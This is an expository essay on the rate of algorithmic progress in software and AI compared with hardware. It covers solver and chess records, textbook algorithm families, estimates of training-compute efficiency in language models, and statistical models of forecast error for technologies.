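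On equal hardware, the best chess program of 2013 was rated 256 points above the best of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year. Nearly all of that gain came with Deep Rybka 3. To compare it with the solver records, a forecaster has to convert points into speed. Thompson and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, so 256 points equal an 11-fold speed-up, or 1.4-fold a year. A rule of thumb from chess forums is that each doubling of processor speed adds 60 points, which implies a 19-fold speed-up, or 1.5-fold a year. If extra speed adds fewer points at the top level, as some of Grace's evidence suggests, the software gain is equivalent to an even larger speed-up.

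Grace also found an older calculation by two chess researchers, David Levy and Monty Newborn, who credited the whole rise in chess programs' ratings between 1978 and 1989 to faster hardware, which let the programs search deeper. She thought this implausible, given how much software contributed later. Thompson and colleagues' statistical estimate for chess has much the same weakness.

Compilers are at the opposite extreme. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and an optimising compiler rearranges those instructions to make them run faster. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed compiling a program with and without optimisations and comparing the speeds. He assumed that optimisation made programs about four times as fast, and that this had taken about 36 years of research. On those assumptions, compilers had doubled the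 speed of programs every 18 years, or improved it by about 4% a year. He estimated that hardware improved by about 60% a year.

This argument is rough because both of Proebsting's inputs are assumptions, and a modern compiler with its optimisations off differs from a compiler from the early 1960s. His measure also leaves out the main benefit of compilers, which is that programmers can write in convenient languages without losing much speed. Still, for compilers to match hardware improving at 60% a year over 36 years, the ratio would have to be about 22 million.

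### A sample drawn from textbooks

All of these records exist because someone cared about the speed of a particular kind of program. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, tried to avoid this bias by starting from textbooks. They listed the problems discussed in 57 textbooks, covering 11 areas of computer science from the 1960s onwards, and traced the history of each problem's algorithms through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 "algorithm families", each made up of the algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting a list.

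They did not time any programs. They used the mathematical formula for how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*, in the worst case. A simple sorting method needs about *n*² steps and a good one about *n* log *n*. With 1,000 items the good method is about 100 times as fast, and with a million items about 50,000 times as fast. If *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the steps that the old and new algorithms need, and *t* is the number of years between them, the yearly improvement is

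(*S*<sub>1</sub> / *S*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup> − 1

Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because researchers had switched from a method whose number of steps grows exponentially to one whose number of steps grows far more slowly. For the rest, the rate of improvement depends on the size of the problem.

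| Size of problem (*n*) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family improves faster than hardware only when *n* exceeds about a trillion. Most families also improved in rare, large steps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. One family, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, went from *n*³ steps in 1977 to *n* steps in 1982. It has not improved since, because any method must read the whole list to find the answer. For such a family, an average yearly rate understates progress during the five years of improvement and overstates it afterward.

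Counting steps by formula could exaggerate progress. Some theoretically fast methods for multiplying matrices have so much fixed overhead that, to Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, nobody has ever used them. To check for exaggeration, they reconstructed more exact step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found nearly the same gains. The families they could not check may be more complicated, which would make large overhead more likely.

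Sherry and Thompson's method can also miss progress. It ignores improvements that leave the worst case unchanged, which include most of the gains in the solver records. The simplex method that became 43,500 times as fast on Bixby's planning problem would show almost no improvement by this measure. The method also ignores better use of memory and of many processors at once. Most importantly for forecasts of AI, they included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes programs that recognise images or play chess by approximation. They suggest that algorithms have been especially important in machine learning because its datasets are large, but they infer this from exact algorithms and did not measure it.

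### Why algorithms and hardware seemed to improve at similar rates

The economist Robin Hanson noticed in the draft findings of Grace's report that algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware, within a factor of two. He found this puzzling because large companies develop computer chips through huge, carefully coordinated research programmes, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy one another. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading chess program of 2013, said he had taken many of his techniques from open-source programs. Solver companies can also catch up quickly. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that several solvers released by Chinese companies since 2019 already rank near the top of standard benchmarks.

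Hanson considered several common causes of progress in algorithms and computer chips. Both fields are digital, which suits them to formal reasoning, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Engineers in both fields use software tools, though neither group gives those tools much credit. Better algorithms might lead to better chip designs, but chip designers do not usually describe their progress that way. He favoured a fourth explanation, that faster computers let researchers try more ideas for algorithms. He later added that some good algorithms may already be known but have so much fixed overhead that they are worth using only on larger machines.

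If faster hardware causes algorithmic progress, that progress should slow down when hardware does. The solver records fit this prediction. Between 1988 and 2003, processors became about 1.6 times as fast each year, and software alone made Bixby's planning problem about twice as fast to solve each year. Koch and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2020, hardware sped up by 16% a year and algorithms by 12% to 22%. But progress in linear programming may have slowed because its developers had used up the best ideas, and the two periods involve different problems.

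In Sherry and Thompson's history, faster computers did not bring faster progress, at least for exact algorithms. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, but that share fell in later decades while hardware was speeding up by Jim Gray's measure of computing. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some families had reached their mathematical limit, and that researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

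Faster hardware can also raise the measured rate of software improvement. Suppose a new algorithm needs *n* steps where the old one needed *n*², an advantage of a factor of *n*. When computers become ten times as fast, users of the new algorithm can solve problems ten times as large, and its advantage on those problems is ten times greater. A researcher who always tests programs on the largest problems of the day would then find software gains that rise in step with hardware, even if nobody had written another algorithm in the meantime. This effect can be large, as in the airlift problems, where the gain was fourfold at one size and 1,700-fold at another.

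The match between software and hardware progress may be less of a coincidence than Hanson supposed, and selection probably explains much of it. People compile records for fields that are doing well, and companies keep funding solvers that keep getting faster. Software usually lagged well behind hardware in the textbook algorithm families, which were chosen less for their success. Even in the successful fields the match is loose, since compilers improved by 4% a year and mixed-integer programming by 80% or more.

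If hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, a forecaster who projects the two separately and multiplies the results will be too optimistic when chip progress slows and too pessimistic when it speeds up. If selection explains the match between their rates, past hardware progress is weak evidence of how fast a particular program will improve.

### Whether software has a typical rate

The table gives the records as yearly rates of improvement where possible. A rate of 1.2 means software alone made the task 1.2 times as fast each year.

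| Domain | Period | Measure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, one planning problem (Bixby) | 1988–2003 | Time on one type of computer | 2.0 |
| Linear programming, next-day planning (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | Time to solve | at least 1.4 |
| Linear programming, many problems (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | Average speed-up | 1.12 |
| Mixed-integer programming (Bixby) | 1991–2015 | Speed-up across versions | 1.8 |
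| Mixed-integer programming (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | Average speed-up | 1.22 |
| SAT solvers (Grace) | 2007–2011 | Best time in competitions | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Magnetic simulations (Grace) | 1970–1995 | Speed-up from methods | 1.9 |
| Chess on equal hardware (Grace) | 2006–2013 | Elo, converted to speed | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Compilers (Proebsting) | about 36 years to 1998 | Speed of compiled programs | 1.04 |
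| Median textbook family (Sherry and Thompson) | since 1940 | Steps, for *n* from a thousand to a billion | 1.06 to 1.28 |
| Go (Grace) | three decades to 2013 | Rank, hardware included | 1 stone |
| Factoring (Grace) | two decades to 2013 | Largest number, hardware included | 5.5 digits |

These rates differ too much for software to have a typical rate of improvement. A 100-fold gain takes about 120 years at the compilers' rate, 33 years at the rate of the median textbook algorithm family with a million items, and under eight years at Bixby's rate for mixed-integer programming. Averaging would not help much, because nearly half of the textbook families barely improved while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The mean depends almost entirely on that 14% and describes hardly any real program.

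The spread of improvement rates is more useful to a forecaster than the average, and some facts about a program help place it within that spread. Programs for large problems have improved faster than programs for small ones. Fields with paying customers and regular competitions, such as solvers and chess, have mostly gained between 10% and 100% a year. A program that has already reached a mathematical limit will not improve by Sherry and Thompson's measure. No single rate, including the rate of hardware, is a safe default. A forecaster who knows only that something is software should allow for a substantial chance of almost no progress.

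## How fast AI's algorithms have improved and why estimates disagree

Solver records compare an old program with a new one on the same computer. For AI, researchers usually pick a level of performance and compare how much computation developers needed in different years to train a model that reached it. Most central estimates of the yearly fall in required computation lie between 1.6-fold and 60-fold. A 100-fold reduction takes about ten years at the lowest of these rates and just over one year at the highest.

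### The first estimates, from image classifiers

The neural network AlexNet cut the error rate to 15% in the 2012 image-recognition contest. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown calculated how much computation later networks needed to match it. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

Most researchers who discussed this figure with Hernandez and Brown found it surprisingly high. Hernandez and Brown argued that it might still be far too low, because the series starts with AlexNet. Matching AlexNet with the methods of a few years earlier would have taken an astronomical amount of computation, so the largest gain came before the series begins. Any series that tracks the computation needed for a fixed level of performance omits the gains made before a system first reached that level.

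Erdil and Besiroglu revised the rate upwards in 2022 by fitting a statistical model to many image classifiers. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a calculator for forecasting transformative AI, gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, with an 80% interval from 1.8 to 6. The calculator includes a "domain transfer multiplier" because other kinds of AI may improve faster or slower than image classifiers. Setting it to 1 means using image classifiers as the reference class.

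### Adding time to a scaling law

For language models, the most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's errors to its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and *E* is a lower limit on the loss for any model. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants.

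Anson Ho and his co-authors modeled improving methods by replacing the number of parameters, *N*, with *N*e<sup>*at*</sup> and the number of words of training text, *D*, with *D*e<sup>*bt*</sup>, where *t* is the year. Each parameter and each word then counts for more as methods improve. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the amount needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e<sup>*a*+*b*</sup> each year. For example, if a parameter and a word both count 1.73 times as much after a year, the computation needed falls threefold. They estimated about the same rate by fitting the formula to models from 2012 to 2023.

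That estimate has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review by Ho, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 using updated data. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

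The formula also keeps the exponents *α* and *β* fixed, so a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every size. Ho and his co-authors tried letting the exponents change over time. A version where progress came only through the exponents predicted held-out data about as badly as a version with no progress, so they left the effect out, but later experiments suggest it was important.

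### Newer estimates

Most tests of AI stop being useful within a year or two, as models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, onto one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Better methods raise *b*. The estimate of *k*, the benefit of computation alone, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

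The weak point is *k*, because it is estimated from families of only four models each. The Llama 2 family implies that algorithms improve by a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. When *k* is lower, extra computation helps less, so the formula attributes more of the same progress to better methods.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, which also published Grace's survey. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training computation. The computation needed to reach that capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Unlike the threefold estimate, this includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length.

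Lines fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that at one level of capability, the line implied that the training computation needed fell 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation, which would imply a fall of more than 200-million-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, critics added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests and that test questions leak into training data, both of which would exaggerate progress. But Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the critics, agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

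In the Epoch AI review, Ho's own best guess for the rate of algorithmic improvement is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Much of the disagreement arises because estimates measure different things. Some measure frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given time. Others measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's performance.

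*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to relate each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad examination, to its training computation, developer and release period. Methods shared across the industry multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period and the last, or by a factor of about 3.5 per year measured between the midpoints of those periods.

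Over the same time, the training computation of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, enough on its own to explain the whole rise in the top score. Better methods mattered much more at lower scores. The computation needed to score 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones. The data cover two and a half years, so the computation needed fell at least 5-fold a year among major developers and 36-fold a year with small ones included.

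The frontier result compares only two models, so it is less secure than the size of the dataset suggests. One of them, GPT-4.5, was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models, which makes better methods look less important. Estimates also depend heavily on which models a researcher selects. Even among models in the dataset from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times as well as those at the 10th. A trend line through the most efficient models of each date will therefore reflect unusual models as well as general progress. In Ho and colleagues' data, switching from the most capable models to those with the best methods raised the estimate from 6 to 9 times a year.

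A regulator who limits the size of training runs needs to know the catch-up rate, because the danger is that someone else will reproduce a known ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for this rate. To keep the same ability out of reach, a limit would have to fall 100-fold within about four years at the low end of that range, or within 14 months at the high end.

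### What counts as a better algorithm

Some similar-looking figures measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, points out that the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training may have little to do with the threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models. It attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one.

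Distillation also makes training appear to need less computation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computation, not counting the original model's training. Distillation saves computation for a company that wants to copy an existing ability, but it requires a model that already has that ability, so forecasts of new abilities should exclude it. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for a similar reason, while Mertens and colleagues counted the use of large models as teachers among a developer's techniques.

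Better training data raises a similar problem. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for any progress that growth in computation does not explain. In September 2026, Patel and Han tested this idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

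Using the newest data and the newest recipe together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold overall. Multiplying their separate gains gives 44-fold. An analyst who adds up published improvements one at a time can overestimate their combined effect in the same way.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is well below threefold. They used at most 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations for each model, left out synthetic data and post-training, and chose only one recipe and one collection of text for each year. But their experiment has a great advantage over the statistical estimates because they controlled the computation, data and recipe.

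A rough check on costs gives a similar answer. Training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cost about $43,000 at the time, and training a model to match it cost $73 seven years later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6 in this fall, better learning algorithms a factor of 5, closer tuning to the chips 2.5 and better data 8. This split is guesswork, but if the hardware figure is right, everything else together cut the cost about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

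### Savings that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments that challenge the assumption of fixed exponents. Researchers at MIT trained small models of two designs. One was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and was standard before 2017. The other was the Transformer, the design behind present language models. For each, the part of the loss above the floor fell as a power of the training computation *C*:

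loss above the floor = *A* × *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>

The exponent *α* was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. When two methods have different exponents, the better one's advantage depends on how much computation is used. The Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to *C* raised to the power (0.093 / 0.067) − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in its computation multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest loss and about 1/29 to reach a lower one.

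Extending these curves to the compute budgets of 2023, and adding other known improvements, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes depend on scale. Newer Transformer components, such as different activation functions, saved little compute, and the proportion saved was about the same at every size tested.

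An invented example shows how this can mislead. In 2020, developers adopt a new method and train models with 1 unit of computation. By 2024, they use the same method with 100 units.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used | 1 | 100 |
| Computation the old method would need | 4 | 4,000 |
| Saving from the new method | 4 times | 40 times |

Software has improved tenfold in four years when measured against the old method, although nobody has changed it since 2020. If the saving continues to grow tenfold with every 100-fold increase in computation, the software gain by 2028 will depend on how much hardware improves. A forecaster who treats hardware and software as separate trends will instead expect another tenfold gain from software by then, whatever happens to hardware.

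| Growth in computation, 2024 to 2028 | Effective compute, separate trends | Effective compute, actual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | unchanged |
| 100-fold | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 10,000-fold | 100,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The separate forecast is right only if computation keeps growing at its old pace. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary Transformers it does not grow at all if the mixture of experts improves efficiency by a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which that factor also rises with scale, which would make even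 more of the recorded progress depend on computation.

The evidence for scale-dependence is direct, but it comes from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated their curves by a factor of at least 10,000 to reach 2023 levels of training computation. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter changes the estimated total gain from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and about 36,000-fold. Scale also cannot explain all of the progress because, according to Epoch AI, models have recently improved without much growth in training computation. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

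Better data, unlike the Transformer, may help large models less than small ones. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from worse text. Forethought cites a paper reporting that filtering eventually stops helping at all. So a rate of progress measured on small models could underestimate how much the Transformer helps large models and overestimate how much data filtering helps them.

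### When to forecast hardware and software together

A forecaster can treat hardware and software as separate series when software improvements cut the computation needed by about the same factor at every scale, as most small changes to the Transformer seem to do. Treating them separately also does little harm over a few years if computation is likely to keep growing as before, because the product of the two will be about right even if the split between them is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training computation for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying this by threefold yearly software progress gives a 15-fold yearly rise in effective compute.

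Computation and algorithmic efficiency need a joint forecast when growth in computation may change, for example because of power shortages, a chip embargo or falling investment. If training computation stopped growing, separate forecasts would still include threefold progress from software. Using larger figures from an earlier version of the MIT experiments, Forethought calculated that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months (about 3.3 times a year) along the historical path of rising computation, but only every 13 months (about 1.9 times a year) at a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Nearly all of the slower rate came from the switch to the Transformer, a one-time change.

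*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for an extreme case. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality *A* by training computation *T* to get capability. The alternative is

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is too little computation to make use of the better algorithm. Under the usual model, capability would rise 100-fold.

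Neither formula shows how developers would behave if computation stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that they may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning for large scale. With fixed budgets, they might look for other kinds of improvement. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. If so, a freeze on computation would slow the discovery of new methods as well as reduce the benefit of existing ones. A cautious forecast for a freeze would start from rates measured at fixed scale and allow for both the possibility that developers adapt and the possibility that discovery slows.

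A joint forecast is also necessary when developers have different budgets. Applying the largest laboratories' rate of progress to a university group would overstate what the group gains from better architectures. It could also understate what the group gains from distillation, which relies on models that the large laboratories have already paid for.

### AI's rate compared with other software

The table gives the estimates as yearly factors. A factor of 2 means that the computation needed for a given result halves each year.

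| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small language models, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.65 |
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gain over LSTMs at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.8 to 6 |
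| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by developers, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, many tests | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | not given |

The fastest recorded rates of improvement for solvers were 1.8 times a year for mixed-integer programming and 2.0 times a year for a single linear-programming problem. The two lowest AI estimates are below these rates, and the next two are only a little above them. AI has clearly improved faster than compilers or the median textbook algorithm, but these four estimates are not far outside the range for successful software.

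The estimates of threefold and above exceed every practical software record that lasted a decade or more. They are also the least certain, and the intervals around two of them overlap the range for solvers. The highest rates include gains from distillation, better data and tuning to tests, which have no counterpart in a solver that must find the exact answer. Solvers are therefore a poor guide for forecasting how cheaply someone could copy an existing AI ability, and the catch-up record, though short, is more relevant.

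Gains can grow with scale outside AI too. CPLEX, for example, improved far more on the large airlift problem than on the small one. AI differs more clearly in how fast its users have increased the scale. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, with much of the growth coming from higher spending, while processors became about 1.6 times as fast each year during the best period for linear programming.

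## Using other technologies' records to set a rate and its margin of error

Forecasters can use past errors in forecasting other technologies to decide how wide a margin of error to allow, and they can use those technologies' improvement rates to correct a rate estimated from only a few years of data. This correction matters for AI because its most relevant records are short.

### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

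Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went back over the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and measured how wrong a simple forecast would have been. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, follows a random walk with drift:

*y* this year = *y* last year + *μ* + shock

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock is a random amount that averages zero. Its standard deviation, *K*, measures how volatile the technology is. For transistors, *μ* was −0.50 and *K* was 0.24, so their cost fell by about 39% in a typical year and by 23% to 52% in roughly two years out of three.

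Shocks in a random walk are permanent. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, a forecaster using this model projects the usual decline from the higher price. A forecaster who fits a straight line through past prices instead assumes the price will soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts. Starting from each possible year in each record, they used the latest five yearly changes to estimate the drift and *K*, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. The raw errors were not comparable across technologies, because an error of 0.2 in the logarithm is ten times *K* for American milk but a quarter of *K* for DNA sequencing. They therefore divided each error by the technology's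 estimated *K*. If the model is right, the scaled errors of all technologies follow the same pattern, so they could test dozens of records together, though each was too short to test alone.

For a forecast *t* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes, the model gives

mean squared scaled error = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The first *t* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly. The term *t*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift. The average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and over *t* years an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by *t*, so its variance is multiplied by *t*². This term is larger than the first when the forecast covers more years than the record. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate *K* from the same few changes. It equals 2 for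 five changes and is close to 1 for a long record.

Suppose a forecaster estimates *K* at 0.24, the value for transistors, and looks five years ahead.

| | 5 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks (*t*) | 5 | 5 |
| Error in the drift (*t*²/*m*) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Factor for estimating *K* | 2 | 1.12 |
| Mean squared scaled error | 20 | 7.0 |
| Typical error in the cost | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

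Each figure in the last row is the square root of the figure above it, multiplied by 0.24 and converted from a logarithm to a factor. At the transistor's average drift, the central forecast is that cost falls 12-fold over the five years. One typical error either way gives a range of 4-fold to 36-fold with five past changes, and 6-fold to 23-fold with 20.

A longer record helps only if the old rate still applies. When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes used in the hindcasts from 4 to 16, errors shrank by about as much as the model predicts for a constant rate. They did not model structural breaks (lasting changes in the rate), although their data contain several. Their measured errors include the effects of those breaks, but a forecaster who expects larger or more frequent breaks needs a wider margin. They also note that improvement in computing has accelerated over long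 periods, so a constant rate may be a fair approximation only over 50 years or less.

### Why the simple margin is too narrow

With independent shocks, the model predicted a mean squared error about half as large as the observed one. Shocks seem to be autocorrelated, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Farmer and Lafond extended the model so that a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carries over into the next. Setting *θ* to 0.63 matched the observed errors well at nearly every forecast length. For the transistor forecast with 20 past changes, this value raises the typical error from a factor of 1.9 to a factor of 2.3.

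It is less clear what this value of *θ*, 0.63, measures. When Farmer and Lafond estimated *θ* separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the pooled errors. Records this short give poor estimates of *θ*, so the mismatch may be mostly estimation error. The 0.63 may also reflect something the model leaves out, such as slow changes in the drift. Many of the data are averages of costs over a year, and averaging can also create autocorrelation.

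Farmer and Lafond used the extended model to forecast the price of solar panels from 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030 is a price about 5.5 times lower than in 2013, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8. Under the model, there is about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, even with a trend of prices falling about 10% a year.

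Faster technologies were also more volatile. Across the 53, a straight line fitted the relationship closely:

*K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement (in logarithms)

Farmer and Lafond had not expected this relationship. They suggest that fast-improving technologies may be riskier investments, or that rapid improvement may magnify fluctuations. If a fast technology follows the relationship, its future cost is harder to predict than a slow one's, but the date at which it reaches a given cost can be predicted about as precisely. For example, in a five-year forecast from ten past changes, using the line above for *K* and ignoring autocorrelation, the typical error for a technology improving by 0.05 a year is a factor of 1.2, or about 3.6 years of progress at that rate. For a technology improving by 0.5 a year, it is a factor of 3.5, or about 2.5 years of progress.

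### Technologies missing from the sample

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which became about 14% more expensive each year, and crude oil. They judged significance from the complete records, which a forecaster at an earlier date would not have had, so the remaining 53 make progress look more dependable than it would have seemed at the time. A forecast for a young technology should therefore include some chance that it will hardly improve. About a fifth of the original technologies failed the significance test, and the chance may be higher for algorithms, since nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's textbook algorithm families barely improved.

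The sample also contains no software. It includes transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes, but Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a category that includes metals. When they removed half of the technologies at random, the errors grew with time in much the same way, so the results do not depend on a few unusual records. This test cannot show whether the results apply to software.

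The random walk may suit some kinds of software better than others. Commercial solvers improve with most new versions, so a forecaster can estimate *K* from their yearly changes. Many textbook algorithms, though, improve only once or twice in decades. A forecaster who applied the formula after five years without a better algorithm would get zero for the drift, *K* and the margin of error, even though a large jump might be coming. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually large shocks in their data, but that result comes mostly from plastics, metals and other industrial chemicals.

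Inconsistent units add further noise. Some records give prices and others costs, and the television sets in the data change from one decade to the next. Farmer and Lafond expect that consistent units would improve the forecasts. Software timed on fixed problems has more consistent units than most of their technologies, so this source of error might be smaller for software, even if its progress is less regular.

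### Why the technology matters more than the formula

In an earlier study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested whether another formula would forecast better. They ran hindcasts with six proposed laws on an overlapping set of 62 technologies. In their generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant proportion each year. In Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant proportion each time total past production doubles. Another law ties cost to yearly production, and the rest combine or delay these effects.

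Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues dropped one combination of the two laws from the final comparison because its forecast errors were large and erratic, even though it fitted past data well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later compared Wright's and Moore's laws using random walks and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

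The two laws perform alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record. Suppose, for illustration, that production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, and nobody can tell from the record whether time or production is responsible. If production later doubles only every four years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall half as fast, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate. The same ambiguity affects AI, so a good hindcast over years of rapid growth in computation gives little assurance that forecasts will be accurate if that growth slows.

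Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the different laws. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast. A forecaster will usually gain more from finding suitable technologies for comparison than from refining the curve.

Nagy and colleagues also treated each technology's pattern of errors as a draw from a common population, and used the data to estimate how far individual technologies departed from the average. This required only three extra numbers. Fitting a separate pattern to each technology would have required 124, too many for short records, while giving them all the same pattern would have ignored real differences. Forecasters can treat the rate of improvement in the same way, but first they need rates for enough technologies.

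### Rates predicted from patents

Measured rates are scarce because collecting them is slow. Christopher Magee, whose MIT group classified technologies by function, began compiling them in 2003. According to MIT News, he worked on one technology at a time, deciding what to measure and then gathering the data. By the time of Singh and colleagues' study, the group had measured rates for 30 technologies, which accounted for less than 15% of US patents.

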